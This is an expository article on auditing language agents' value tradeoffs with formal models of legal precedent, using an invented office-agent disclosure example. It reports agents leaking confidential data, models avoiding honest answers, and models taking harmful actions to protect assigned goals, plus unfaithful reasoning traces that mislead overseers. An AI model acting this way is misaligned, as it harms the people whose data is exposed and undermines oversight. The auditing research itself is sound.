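# Auditing how language agents weigh competing values, using formal models of precedent

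## Precedent, competing values and what an audit has to show

A precedent-based audit of a language agent examines how the agent decides when values such as safety and confidentiality conflict. The method comes from artificial intelligence and law, a research field that began building computer models of legal argument in the 1970s. *Computational Models of Legal Argument*, by Bench-Capon, Atkinson and colleagues, traces that history from early work on US tax cases to programs such as HYPO and CATO, which compared a new dispute with decided ones and produced arguments for both sides. Models in this tradition record the reasons favoring each side of a decided case and which side won, then infer what that implies for the next case. Applied to an agent, they would turn its past decisions into a small body of case law that an outsider could read and dispute.

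### Agents and value tradeoffs

A language agent is a system built around a large language model. It takes actions, such as sending messages or searching files, as well as answering questions. The philosophical paper *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes a language agent as a language model within a larger architecture that allows long-term planning. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) add that such systems pursue goals "with little to no human oversight".

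A value tradeoff is a decision in which serving one value means giving up some of another. An agent that handles a company's mail may have to choose between answering a colleague fully and keeping a third person's confidence. The agent's owner cannot settle every such choice beforehand. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) likewise argues that someone who delegates spending decisions cannot state a preference for every situation the model will meet, so the model's own tendencies determine the remaining choices.

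*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tests these decisions in simulated companies, where an agent searches mail, chats and meeting notes and then writes to a recipient. Each of the 125 scenarios normally held four entries that the recipient needed and four that the recipient should not see. Nine models, none newer than 2025, leaked at least one sensitive entry in between 15.8% and 50.9% of scenarios. An agent could have conveyed everything necessary without leaking anything, but agents that conveyed more also tended to leak more, with a correlation of 0.40. DeepSeek-R1, which leaked least, conveyed only 53% of what recipients needed. A correlation of that size leaves room for some leaks to be simple mistakes. Qwen 2.5, for example, conveyed less than GPT-5 and leaked more often.

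The problem persists in newer models. In *AgentCIScope*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 12 agents on 936 tasks. The best agent (Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code) leaked information in 32.5% of tasks, and the worst (Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent framework) in 94.4%. They had tuned the instructions to invite oversharing, so the figures probably overstate how often agents leak in ordinary use. In one example, a personnel officer asks an agent running on GPT-6 Astra to send a hiring manager an update on a job candidate. The agent includes a background check it found among the documents, though the update did not require it.

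### Why one decision reveals so little

An auditor cannot tell from that one incident alone why the agent shared the material, because different causes would produce the same message. The agent may have ranked a complete update above the candidate's privacy, or it may have assumed that a hiring manager has a right to see background checks. It may also have copied the material without registering that it was sensitive, in which case it did not weigh the values at all. *Growth First, Care Second* (2026), a study of how language models answer everyday dilemmas, notes that a single option can embody several values at once, so even a deliberate choice does not show which of them decided it.

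Chance also affects whether an agent leaks information. When Guo and colleagues ran each task five times instead of once, leakage rose by 4 to 19 percentage points, which means agents sometimes withheld information on one run and disclosed it on another.

An auditor can learn more from a series of decisions by changing one consideration and holding the rest fixed. If an agent gives a manager an employee's home address when the employee has agreed, and refuses when the employee has not, then consent made the difference, at least in that setting. But with six considerations, each present or absent, there are 2^6 = 64 possible situations and 2^64 ways of assigning "disclose" or "withhold" to them. Each new situation observed rules out half of the remaining assignments, so 2^54 remain after ten. To rule out more from the same observations, the auditor needs an assumption that relates situations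 to each other, for instance that an extra reason for disclosing never turns a disclosure into a refusal. Models of precedent supply such assumptions, but the auditor has to test whether a given agent satisfies them.

Asking an agent what it values is not enough, because the priorities it states can differ from those it shows in concrete conflicts. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) compared ten models' priorities on abstract questions with their priorities in concrete conflicts. For each of ten values, an average of 7.8 models shifted in the same direction, and for tradition and benevolence all ten did. In the concrete conflicts, models tended to give less priority to broad, system-oriented values and more to practical and personal ones. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that relative priorities are hard to infer without making good values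 compete, but that forcing a choice between two options makes the answers sensitive to framing. Reviewing this literature, *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) nonetheless concludes that models do show structured priorities, though these depend on how researchers elicit them.

The privacy benchmarks cannot fill the gap, because their designers wanted clear right answers. Guo and colleagues kept an item on the protected list only if its disclosure was judged inappropriate under all three simulated attitudes to privacy, from strict to relaxed, and they checked that the agent could finish the task without it. This makes scoring clean but discards the decisions with serious arguments on both sides, which are the ones an audit of weighing needs.

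### How precedent works

Courts have long had to explain contested decisions and take them into account in later cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* explains that in common-law systems, such as those of England and the United States, a precedent is an earlier decision that helps to make the law. Later courts must respect it even when they think it wrong, unless they have the power to overrule it. The idea is that like cases should be decided alike. No two cases match in every detail, so "like" has to mean the same in all relevant respects, and lawyers argue about which respects are relevant.

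The encyclopedia's example concerns property held in trust, which one person manages for the benefit of another. A trustee wrongly gives some of it to a recipient who knew nothing of the wrong but paid nothing, and a court orders the recipient to return it. In a later case the facts are the same, except that the recipient then used the property as security for a loan. The later court may let this recipient keep it. Lawyers call this distinguishing, which means declining to follow a precedent by pointing to a relevant difference. The new ruling must keep the conditions of the old one, add to them, and still give the old result on the old facts. The court also cannot rely on a fact that was already present in the first case, such as the recipient's good faith, because that would amount to calling the first decision a mistake.

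Theorists disagree about what in a precedent is binding. One account treats it as a rule, and another looks to the principles behind it. A third, which the encyclopedia credits to Grant Lamond, treats a precedent as a decision on the balance of reasons in one dispute, which later courts must accept as correct. This account suits an audit of weighing best, and the reason model formalizes it by testing new decisions against the priorities among reasons set by old ones. A known weakness of the account is that a court that dislikes a precedent can use any trivial difference to avoid following it. The usual reply is that the difference must strengthen the argument for the other side, but this requires some view of what counts as an argument. An auditor faces the same difficulty, since almost any inconsistency can be explained away by inventing a new distinction afterwards, which is a good reason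 to write down the relevant considerations before looking at the results.

Several researchers have already applied these ideas to AI. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares models with judges, because both must apply general language to unforeseen situations, and likens training data to precedent. Models and judges do share this problem, but training data resemble precedent only loosely, because they shape what a model is likely to produce, whereas a precedent binds even a judge who would prefer another result. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) mentions early technical work that borrows legal methods for keeping decisions consistent, including the reuse of a model's earlier decisions.

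An office agent has more reason than a private person to be consistent with its past decisions because, like an institution, it deals with many people on someone else's authority. If it releases one employee's medical record but protects the record of a colleague in the same position, the first employee has a complaint. By contrast, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that individuals feel free to reconsider, and that an earlier choice raises no presumption about the next one unless somebody has come to rely on it. Even for an office agent, consistency does not justify repeating an error. Its past decisions are therefore evidence of how it weighs values, but they become a standard for its future conduct only once somebody with the authority to do so has endorsed them.

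### What an audit has to deliver

Bengio and colleagues define an audit as a formal review of whether an organisation or system complies with relevant standards, policies or procedures. For many value tradeoffs no standard determines the answer, so the audit has to do more than check compliance. It has to show which considerations were present, which earlier decisions are relevant and which reason prevailed, in a form that a person can check without taking the agent's word for it. It also has to give people grounds for challenge. Contestability is the ability of an affected person or an overseer to challenge a decision on stated grounds and have it changed. Someone might object that information treated as confidential never was, or that the agent treated a colleague's identical request differently. A readable account is of little use to that person if nobody has to respond to the objection.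 *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) likewise lists auditability, legibility and human oversight as separate principles for managing AI agents.

There is some evidence that a formal model of precedent can improve oversight of an agent. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues, 2025) describes ARIEL, a system that decides whether an agent may share a user's data by checking whether one of the user's earlier decisions entails the answer. If the user let a bank have their full Social Security number to open an account, ARIEL concludes that the agent may send part of the number to the same bank for the same purpose. A language model sorts the details of each request into hierarchies, and a rule-based component draws the conclusion. If earlier decisions do not settle the request, it goes to the user. ARIEL cut the error in recognising requests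 that the user would approve by up to 40.6% compared with a language model that reasoned freely from the same earlier decisions. This error was measured by F1 score, which counts both missed and mistaken approvals. The user can also look up the earlier decision behind each answer.

In ARIEL, though, the rules make the decision. In an ordinary agent, a language model decides in some other way, and the auditor uses a formal model to reconstruct the decision afterwards. The reconstruction might fit every recorded decision and still misdescribe how the agent reached them. Such an explanation has false legibility, meaning that it is easy to read and check but untrue of the process. It could be worse than no explanation because of what Bengio and colleagues call automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated systems without enough scrutiny. A neat table of precedents may reassure an overseer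 who would have stayed wary of an opaque system. The agent's reasoning trace, the text it writes while working towards an answer, is not enough to confirm the account either, because such text is often unfaithful to the actual decision process, as Flemings and colleagues note.

How much this objection matters depends on what the account is used for. An employee who shows that the agent treated two relevantly identical requests differently has found a fault, whatever happened inside the model. An overseer who wants to predict what the agent will do next month needs much more, because a reconstruction that only fits past decisions gives no assurance about a new case.

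### The office agent

In a small invented example, an office agent receives requests for information about a person and must either disclose or withhold it. Six factors may be present, each a recurring fact pattern that favours one of the two decisions.

| For disclosure | For withholding |
|---|---|
| d1: someone's safety is at risk | w1: someone gave the information in confidence |
| d2: the person has consented | w2: the requester is unverified |
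| d3: the requester has an official role | w3: the information concerns health |

The agent has decided two cases. In the first, c1, an employee has told the personnel office in confidence where she is staying. The head of security, whose identity the agent has confirmed, asks for the address because someone has threatened to go there and hurt her. The agent discloses the address because her safety is at risk.

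In the second case, c2, a claims officer at the company's insurer asks why an employee is on leave. The agent knows the officer's name and role from earlier correspondence but cannot confirm that the officer sent this message. A leave calendar open to the whole team gives a medical reason, so confidentiality is not an issue. The agent withholds the reason because it cannot verify the requester.

| Case | Factors for disclosure | Factors for withholding | Decision | Reason |
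|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | d1, d3 | w1 | Disclose | d1 |
| c2 | d3 | w2, w3 | Withhold | w2 |

The example takes the reasons in the last column as given. In an audit of a real agent, much of the work is finding out whether there was such a reason.

An auditor begins by listing the considerations that ought to matter, then collects the agent's decisions and describes them as cases. The auditor next tests whether the decisions are consistent with one another and tries to relate the factors to the values behind them. The auditor then compares the result with the agent's reasoning text and the model's internal activity, and checks whether the formal account predicts decisions not used to build it. People can then use the account to challenge decisions that affect them.

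## Listing the considerations and recording decisions as cases

Decisions that look very different can depend on the same consideration. Bench-Capon's *HYPO'S Legacy* recalls a line of cases in which courts treated a scaffold, an elevator, a bottle of aerated water and a coffee urn as relevantly similar to a car, because each was dangerous without looking it. Similarly, an office agent's log may contain a request for a home address and a request for a list of medicines. The two requests share almost no words, but both decisions may depend on whether somebody is in danger. Before comparing decisions, an auditor therefore needs an intermediate vocabulary, between the raw facts and the outcome. Most later work takes its vocabulary from HYPO and CATO, two programs about American trade secrets law.

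### Dimensions in HYPO

Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley built HYPO at the University of Massachusetts in the 1980s. It deals with disputes in which one company, the plaintiff, accuses another, the defendant, of misusing its secret. The law protects valuable information that its owner made reasonable efforts to keep secret. In *Compare and Contrast*, Ashley and Rissland (1987) aimed the method at fields that may lack strong causal theories or well-understood regularities. That description fits the behaviour of language agents fairly well.

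HYPO describes a dispute by its dimensions, which are legally relevant aspects of a case whose values range from most favourable to the plaintiff to most favourable to the defendant. The dimension for security measures, for instance, has eight points, from minimal precautions up to non-disclosure agreements with employees. The parties can argue about where along the range a dimension stops favouring one side and starts favouring the other. But Bench-Capon and colleagues count ten of HYPO's 13 dimensions that are just true or false, such as whether the defendant paid a bribe.

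Bench-Capon uses the example of police searching a car without a warrant to show how dimensions represent a tradeoff. The dimensions here are urgency and privacy. At one end of the urgency scale the police never need a warrant, and for an intimate body search they always do. In between, courts trade urgency against privacy, so past cases can be plotted as points, with the law as a line between them. HYPO had only 33 cases, many of which used no more than four or five dimensions, so it argues from individual cases instead of fitting the line statistically. *Waiting on Weighting* (Ashley and Rissland, 1988) describes putting off assigning weights for as long as possible. An auditor has good reason to do the same, because a weight chosen at the start is the auditor's own opinion and may later be mistaken for a finding about the agent.

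### Factors and the hierarchy in CATO

Vincent Aleven and Ashley developed CATO in Pittsburgh in the 1990s to teach law students to argue from cases. It replaces HYPO's dimensions with 26 factors, 13 for each side. A factor is either present or absent and always favours the same side. For example, bribing an employee favours the plaintiff, and a product that others could reverse-engineer favours the defendant. Many factors are points or ranges on those dimensions. An analyst reads the facts and decides which factors apply, and the program works only with that list. This makes cases easy to compare, but the analyst now decides where a dimension stops favouring one side and starts favouring the other, so the parties can no longer argue about it.

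CATO also arranges its 26 factors in a hierarchy, below 11 abstract factors and five issues. The abstract factors are intermediate concerns, such as whether the defendant used questionable means. The issues are at the top and include whether the plaintiff kept the information secret. A factor can count for or against the concern above it. For example, deception supports a finding of questionable means, and honest reverse engineering counts against it. *Using background knowledge in case-based legal reasoning* (Aleven, 2003) presents this hierarchy as the middle-level knowledge that attorneys use to judge how much a difference between two cases matters.

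The six factors of the office agent fit into a small hierarchy of the same kind.

| Issue | Intermediate concern | Factors for it | Factors against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the requester have a good claim to the information? | Urgent need | d1 (safety at risk) | none |
| Does the requester have a good claim to the information? | Standing of the requester | d3 (official role) | w2 (unverified) |
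| Does the person's privacy stand in the way? | Privacy interest | w1 (given in confidence), w3 (health) | d2 (consent) |

### The three-step argument

Both programs argue in three steps. One side cites a precedent that resembles the new case and was decided in that side's favor. The other side distinguishes that precedent or cites a counterexample, which is a precedent with the opposite outcome that matches the new case at least as well. The first side then rebuts. HYPO ranks one precedent as closer than another only if it shares with the new case every dimension that the other shares, plus at least one more. A precedent that matches on three dimensions is therefore not automatically closer than one that matches on two, because the two may not be among the three.

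Only some differences count as distinctions. Prakken, in *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint*, defines them exactly. Let pro(c) be the factors in precedent c that favour its outcome, and con(c) the factors against it. If someone wants to decide a new case f the same way, the relevant differences are

D(c, f) = (pro(c) \ pro(f)) ∪ (con(f) \ con(c)),

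where A \ B means everything in A that is not in B. The opponent can point to support that the precedent had and the new case lacks, or to a new objection that the precedent did not have to overcome. Any other difference makes the new case stronger than the old one. Prakken proves that a consistent case base forces a decision exactly when some precedent with that outcome has no relevant difference from the new case.

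Suppose someone writes to the office agent, claiming to be the company's first-aid officer. They say an employee has collapsed and ask which medicines he takes. The agent cannot confirm who they are. The employee once listed his medicines in a note to the whole team, so confidentiality is not an issue. In this request, f, considerations d1 and d3 favor disclosure, while w2 and w3 favor withholding.

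The side that favours disclosure cites c1, in which the agent gave the head of security a threatened employee's address. The two cases share d1 and d3. The other side computes the differences:

D(c1, f) = ({d1, d3} \ {d1, d3}) ∪ ({w2, w3} \ {w1}) = {w2, w3}.

The side arguing for withholding can object that this requester is unverified and that the information concerns health. It cannot use the absence of w1 from the new request, f, because disclosure is easier to justify when the information was not shared in confidence. It can also cite c2 as a counterexample, because c2 shares d3, w2 and w3 with f and the agent withheld the information in that case.

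The hierarchy is useful in the rebuttal, where one side can downplay a distinction by arguing that it makes no real difference at the level of the concern above it. *A formalisation of argumentation schemes for legal case-based reasoning in ASPIC+* (Prakken, Wyner and colleagues, 2013) defines two ways to do this. If two factors share an ancestor in the hierarchy, one can substitute for the other when they favour the same side, or cancel it when they favour opposite sides. Here the disclosure side can downplay w3 by substitution, because the earlier case contained w1, which belongs to the same concern, and the agent disclosed the address despite w1.

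The distinction w2 is harder to remove. Under the definitions, d3 could cancel it, because an official role and doubt about identity bear on the same concern from opposite directions. But c2 contained the same pair, and there the agent withheld because of w2. An official role also means little if the writer may not hold it. Ashley and Aleven (1997), in *Reasoning Symbolically About Partially Matched Cases*, report that CATO blocks interpretations that other factors strongly contradict, and this cancellation may be one of them. The withholding side can therefore emphasise w2, which means presenting it as a difference in the concern itself. The head of security had standing to ask, and the writer of this message may have none.

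The disclosure side still has to answer c2. For a precedent that ended in withholding, the withholding factors are the pro factors, so

D(c2, f) = ({w2, w3} \ {w2, w3}) ∪ ({d1, d3} \ {d3}) = {d1}.

Nobody's safety was at risk in c2. No other factor belongs to the concern of urgent need, so nothing can substitute for d1 or cancel it, and the disclosure side can emphasise it. Each precedent now has one serious difference from the new request. HYPO and CATO would leave the decision to the user at this point, but the user now knows that the open question is whether danger to a person outweighs doubt about who is asking. Rissland and Ashley's *Hypotheticals as Heuristic Device* describes how HYPO tests an argument by inventing situations close to a given one. An auditor can do the same by removing w2 or d1 from the request and seeing whether the agent's answer changes.

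The outcome depends on how close two factors must be before one can replace or cancel the other. The example required them to share an intermediate concern. Prakken and colleagues accept any shared ancestor, while Bench-Capon (2021), in *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions*, adds that a closer ancestor makes the move more persuasive. If a shared issue were enough, d1 and w2 could cancel each other, so each side could explain away the other's best point. The open question would then disappear because of how somebody drew the table.

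A single difference that nothing offsets can also defeat an argument in a real dispute, as Prakken and colleagues show. Tony Mason, a bartender, gave a cocktail recipe to a sales representative of the Jack Daniel's distillery, which later built a promotion around the drink. The precedent for Mason is a case won by Bryce, a software company whose prospective customer had copied its methods after a presentation. Mason's recipe was easier to reverse-engineer, but the drink's uniqueness offsets that. Mason had no promise of secrecy, but his security measures can substitute for one. Bryce could also show that the two products were identical, and nothing in Mason's record substitutes for that, so the argument fails. The jury nevertheless found for Mason. Prakken and colleagues suggest that the drinks may have been so obviously identical that nobody mentioned it, and that the analyst therefore left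 the factor out. An auditor who codes an agent's messages can easily leave out a factor for the same reason.

### Choosing factors for an agent

As a list of factors grows, the possible combinations soon outnumber the available cases. In *Factors, Issues and Values*, Al-Abdulkarim, Atkinson and Bench-Capon calculate that 13 factors a side allow 2^13 = 8,192 combinations for each party, and so about 67 million possible contests, whereas CATO had 148 cases. In a test on 186 cases, a version of HYPO made no prediction on 50, though it was correct on 93% of the others. IBP, a later program by Stefanie Brüninghaus and Ashley, made no prediction on only one. It decides each of five issues separately, so if every issue has three factors a side, there are only 5 × 64 = 320 contests to settle.

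If the list of considerations is too short, two cases will eventually have identical factors and opposite outcomes. For example, the agent might answer the first-aid officer's message and refuse another with the same four factors. Since an agent's decisions vary from run to run, the auditor should repeat both requests before changing the list. If the agent still answers one and refuses the other, the list probably lacks a consideration, perhaps whether the information would help in the emergency.

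Some factors match the decisions only because they restate the outcome. "Disclosure would be inappropriate", for example, fits every refusal but doesn't explain why any of them was made. A fair test is whether a reader who does not know the decision can tell from the request and the documents that the factor applies. A factor can predict outcomes well without being circular. IBP gives special treatment to "knock-out" factors, which raise the favoured side's chance of winning by at least 80% over its baseline, and these describe conduct that the law plainly condemns or encourages.

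A factor also has to keep its direction when other factors are present. Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues give the example of a man who dislikes jogging when it is hot or wet, but likes to jog in the rain on a hot day. The office agent's d3 may reverse in the same way. An official role usually supports disclosure, but it may count against disclosure when a manager asks about their own employee's health. If the decisions show such a reversal, the auditor should split d3 into two factors, one for roles that need the information and one for roles that give power over the person.

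Yes/no factors are easy to apply, but they hide differences of degree. In one of Prakken's examples, the plaintiff in the precedent had restricted visitors' entry, while the plaintiff in the new case had only controlled access to the premises. A factor for taking security measures applies to both plaintiffs, so the defendant can't use the difference to distinguish the precedent. A dimension would let the defendant argue that the new plaintiff did less. Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues found that CATO's factor for whether a secret could be reverse-engineered should have been a dimension. Perhaps anyone could reverse-engineer anything with enough time and expertise, so courts ask whether the secret was "readily ascertainable", and several plaintiffs won even though the factor was present. A factor should probably become a dimension if the outcomes of its cases vary with the degree to which it was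 present.

The drawback of dimensions is that somebody has to order their values and say which side they favour. Ashley treated a defendant's competitive advantage as a point for the plaintiff. Bench-Capon and colleagues report the criticism that courts more often treat the lack of an advantage as a point for the defendant. Prakken proposes a model that requires only the direction of change that helps each side, not a point where the dimension switches from favouring one side to favouring the other. For the office agent, w2 would suit this treatment, since doubt about a sender can be slight or serious.

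The absence of a factor is ambiguous too. The factor d2 is missing from c1 whether the employee refused consent or nobody asked her. In CATO, a factor's absence is normally neutral. Bench-Capon notes that security measures are the one exception. One factor records that they were taken and another that none were, and a case with half-hearted measures may have neither. The auditor can likewise add "the person refused" as a separate factor that favors withholding.

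Counting every absence as a factor for the other side is simpler but can change the result. Suppose a neighbour with no official role, whose identity the agent has confirmed, asks for the address in c1 because of the same threat. The recorded reason for c1 was d1 alone. If pro(c1) contains only that reason, the two cases have no relevant difference and c1 supports disclosure. But if the auditor records "no official role" as a factor for withholding, the neighbour's request faces an objection that c1 lacked, and the agent may refuse. Prakken shows that this happens only in models where the reason can be just some of the winning side's factors. In models that count all of them, the missing role is already a difference.

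A flat list is quicker to write than a hierarchy and leaves less to dispute, but it allows strange rebuttals. Bench-Capon criticises a scheme in which a plaintiff can excuse the absence of deception by pointing either to bribery, which is sensible because both are improper means, or to the fact that the information in the precedent was available elsewhere, which has nothing to do with deception. Grouping factors by issue removes the second reply. But a hierarchy relies on assumptions about the agent that may be false. If the agent readily passes on confidences in an emergency but still guards health information, w1 cannot substitute for w3. In a later article, Bench-Capon reports that flat and hierarchical representations can constrain different cases and argues that the flat one gives the correct outcome where they differ. A cautious auditor could use the hierarchy to organise arguments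 and the flat list to test consistency.

Someone also has to define when each factor applies, and the wording can decide a case. In the office example, "unverified" covers a claims officer whom the agent knows but whose message it cannot confirm. If the definition excluded that officer, c2 would no longer include w2, the reason for withholding. The company's privacy staff could help write the definitions because they know its rules, employees because they know what they regard as private, and an outside auditor because they have less interest in a flattering result. The agent is a poor choice of author, because the priorities it states may differ from those it acts on. If two people code the same request differently, the definitions need more work. Definitions should also refer to what the agent could see, because a threat known only to the security office cannot have been the agent's reason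 for disclosing an address.

### Hand-made lists and open-ended work

Critics can object that factor lists are made by hand and suit narrow fields of law, whereas an agent may receive requests that nobody foresaw. CATO's list could draw on the Restatement of Torts, an established summary of the law, but it still changed as the cases grew from HYPO's 33 to CATO's 148, and 12 of CATO's 26 factors have no counterpart among HYPO's dimensions. Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues add that CATO's reasoning suits only the settled period of a body of case law, after courts have worked out what matters and before social change unsettles it. An agent in a new job has no settled case law to draw on. AcaWiki's *Evaluating a learning environment for case-based argumentation skills* also points out that the CATO paper it summarises does not explain how the hierarchy came about, which makes the procedure hard to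 copy.

The history of the trade secrets list also supports a reply. All but one of HYPO's dimensions survive in CATO as one or more factors, and most of the additions concern how the defendant obtained the information, so the list grew while keeping most of its original content. Researchers have also applied the approach to other subjects, and HYPO's successors dealt with tax deductions for home offices and with personal bankruptcy. *A Methodology for Designing Systems to Reason with Legal Cases* (2016) describes how to build such programs from the precedents of a given field, and *ANGELIC Secrets*, by Al-Abdulkarim, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, mentions evaluations in several areas of law. These examples show that experts can make a new list for a new legal subject, but the critic asks for more than that.

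An audit can also be limited to one kind of decision, such as the release of information about a person. Decisions of one kind differ mostly in their facts, and factors are meant to abstract from facts, as the coffee urn and scaffold examples show. Language models may also reduce the work of finding factors in ordinary text.

A list of factors leaves out influences that nobody would consider reasons, such as the politeness or length of a request. An auditor can look for these by rewording a request while keeping its factors fixed. Some requests will also raise a consideration that the list lacks. The auditor should record these requests as outside the list, because forcing them under the nearest factor would make the case base look more complete than it is.

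## Collecting the agent's decisions when values conflict

Once the auditor has a list of factors, they collect decisions to describe with it. If an office agent has worked for some months, the auditor can draw on its log of real requests. The auditor can also write dilemmas for the agent, or build sets of nearly identical requests in which one factor changes at a time.

### Logs and constructed dilemmas

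Logs record what the agent did for real people, but most of it is ordinary work. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus et al., 2025) sampled 700,000 conversations from a week of traffic to Anthropic's assistant Claude and kept the 308,210 in which the answer called for judgement. To protect users' privacy, language models read the conversations, labelled the values in them, and discarded any label that came from only a few conversations. The labels covered 3,307 distinct values, of which the most common were helpfulness (23.4% of conversations) and professionalism (22.9%). Claude strongly resisted what the user wanted in only 3.0% of conversations.

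Factors also tend to occur together in a log. If every unverified requester asked about health, no analysis of the log can separate w2 from w3.

Auditors can construct dilemmas to test value conflicts that are missing from the agent's logs. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes more than 300,000 generated scenarios that made twelve models favour one value over another. In the scenarios where the models disagreed most, they violated their developers' written specifications 5 to 13 times as often, which suggests that the specifications are unclear or contradictory there. An auditor could likewise run draft dilemmas through several models and keep the ones on which the models disagree. Dilemmas chosen this way are unusual, so the agent's refusal rate on them is a poor guide to its refusal rate at work.

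An agent may also behave better than usual when the task description states the conflict outright. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) leaves the conflict out of the description, so that it emerges only as the agent works. The benchmark contains 4,335 such tasks in 394 simulated environments. Each task has two model solutions, one favouring each value, with checkpoints for the actions that distinguish them. An auditor of the office agent should similarly decide in advance which actions count as disclosing the address, such as sending it or pasting it into a shared document.

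### Paired scenarios for the office agent

Each of the 64 possible situations in the office example has six neighbours that differ from it in one factor, which makes 64 × 6 / 2 = 192 pairs. These are the neighbours of c1, the case of the threatened employee's address:

| Change to c1 | New request |
|---|---|
| Remove d1 | Nobody has threatened her, and the head of security is updating a contact list |
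| Remove d3 | A neighbour with no official role, whose identity the agent has confirmed, reports the threat and asks |
| Remove w1 | She has told the whole team where she is staying |
| Add d2 | She has agreed that security may have the address |
| Add w2 | The agent cannot confirm that the head of security sent the message |
| Add w3 | The address is that of a clinic where she is a patient |

Suppose the agent withholds the address when the danger (d1) is removed but still discloses it when the official role (d3) is removed. Then the danger made the difference in c1 and the official role did not, which supports recording d1 as the reason. Removing one factor at a time can mislead when either of two factors is enough for disclosure. If d1 and d2 are both present, removing either one may change nothing, even though the agent would withhold the address if both were removed. The full set of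 64 situations also includes the one with neither factor.

Removing a threat from a message also makes it shorter and calmer, so the auditor should replace the threat with a neutral sentence of similar length. The auditor should also write each situation in several ways. With five wordings and four runs of each, the office agent's 64 situations need 64 × 5 × 4 = 1,280 runs, or 20 per situation. Twelve factors would need 81,920 runs at the same rate. For a list that long, it makes more sense to start from real cases and build only their neighbours, the situations that differ from a real case in one factor. Fifty cases with twelve neighbours each give at most 650 situations and 13,000 runs.

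### Answers that vary from run to run

Twenty runs give only a rough estimate of how often the agent discloses. If it discloses in all 20, its true rate of disclosure could still be as low as 83%, at the 95% confidence level. If it discloses in 16, the true rate could be from 56% to 94%. These ranges are too narrow, because they are calculated as if the runs were independent, and runs with the same wording probably resemble each other.

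The models of precedent require one outcome per case. A majority vote would turn a split of 11 to 9 into a precedent, and two such near-ties could later look like a contradiction when the agent had chosen almost at random both times. It is safer to set a threshold beforehand, perhaps 18 runs out of 20, and mark any case below it as unsettled. The auditor should then check what causes the variation. If the agent discloses in every run with three of the wordings and in no run with the other two, its decision depends on the wording. Either the list of factors is incomplete or the agent is responding to something irrelevant.

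The order of the options can have a similar effect. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between two tasks and then do the one they chose. Several models strongly favoured one position, so the researchers randomised the order and estimated the bias separately. Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed (2025), in *Are We Aligned?*, ran each prompt 50 times and posed each conflict in both directions, for instance sacrificing fairness for privacy and privacy for fairness. They used only the eight most consistent of their 23 models in the last task. Excluding inconsistent models makes sense when comparing models, but an auditor has one agent to examine, and its inconsistency is part of the finding.

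The agent also needs options besides disclosing and withholding. In *Mind the Gap*, 24 models could answer "depends" or "equal preference" when asked which of two values mattered more. Leaving those answers out of the ranking made it match many models' forced choices in concrete dilemmas much better. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. When the models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, many did so most of the time, and the correlation fell to around zero or below. Forced choice had made them look more decided than they were. An office agent may pass the request to a manager or ask the sender to call back. An auditor who records these responses as "withhold" will overcount refusals.

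### How models settle value conflicts

Some researchers have tried to put numbers on the weighing itself. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, borrowed a model of polite speech from psychology. A speaker has tasted someone's cake, privately gives it one to five stars, and picks one of eight remarks, such as "not amazing". The model scores each remark u as

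U(u) = ω_inf · U_inf(u) + ω_soc · U_soc(u) + ω_pre · U_pre(u).

U_inf measures how well the remark conveys the speaker's real opinion, and U_soc measures how pleasant the conveyed opinion is for the listener. U_pre measures how well the remark projects the balance between honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to show. That balance, φ, runs from 0 (all kindness) to 1 (all honesty). The speaker picks each remark with probability proportional to exp(αU), so a higher α makes the speaker more likely to pick the highest-scoring remark.

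Murthy's team fitted these weights to the choices of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Versions that reasoned before answering had a φ about 0.2 higher than those that did not. Instructions to be informative or to be kind shifted the models in the expected direction, and by more than they shift people. The fitted weights had half the error of randomly drawn weights on choices left out of the fit (0.03 against 0.06), but random weights are a weak baseline. The weights are easy to interpret because the researchers fixed in advance the three things a speaker could care about. An auditor cannot assume that an agent cares about the same three.

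A model can also avoid this conflict. All 20 models that Wang and colleagues tested tended to skip questions when the asker would not want to hear the honest answer. If an agent can choose its tasks, a log of finished work would not include its decisions to skip a task.

*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, the comparison of ten models' abstract and concrete priorities, also tested how easily those priorities change. Its 1,440 questions came from 36 scenario templates covering 12 pairs of opposed values. Each model argued for a value, argued against it, or answered without a role. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, the value scored highest when the model argued for it and lowest when the model argued against it. When the prompt demanded an immediate choice and forbade compromise, all ten models gave more priority to security and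 less to pleasure. However, no model was negative on average about independence or concern for all people, even when asked to criticise them. An office agent always works under some role, so the auditor should test it with the instructions it has at work.

*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* tests whether a conflict can be broken down into what is at stake on each side. Its authors, Jaipersaud and Creager, paired 14 goals with 18 harms to make 252 conflicts in which the model (Qwen2.5-32B) could keep its goal only by doing the harm. They first had the model compare goals with goals and harms with harms. This gave each goal i an importance G and each harm j a severity H. They then predicted how strongly the model leaned towards the harmful option in each mixed conflict:

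D_ij ≈ a + b · G_i − c · H_j.

The formula explained 56% of the variation in conflicts left out of the fit, compared with 23% for goals alone and 30% for harms alone. Letting the effect of a goal depend on the harm it was paired with raised the figure only to 59%, so when the model answered with a single token, it behaved roughly as if it were adding up weights. A version of the formula that estimated a separate effect for each goal and harm from the conflicts themselves reached 81%, which suggests that comparing goals only with other goals misses part of how they count against a harm.

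### Multiple choice, free text and tools

Jaipersaud and Creager then put 94 of the conflicts to the model in other forms.

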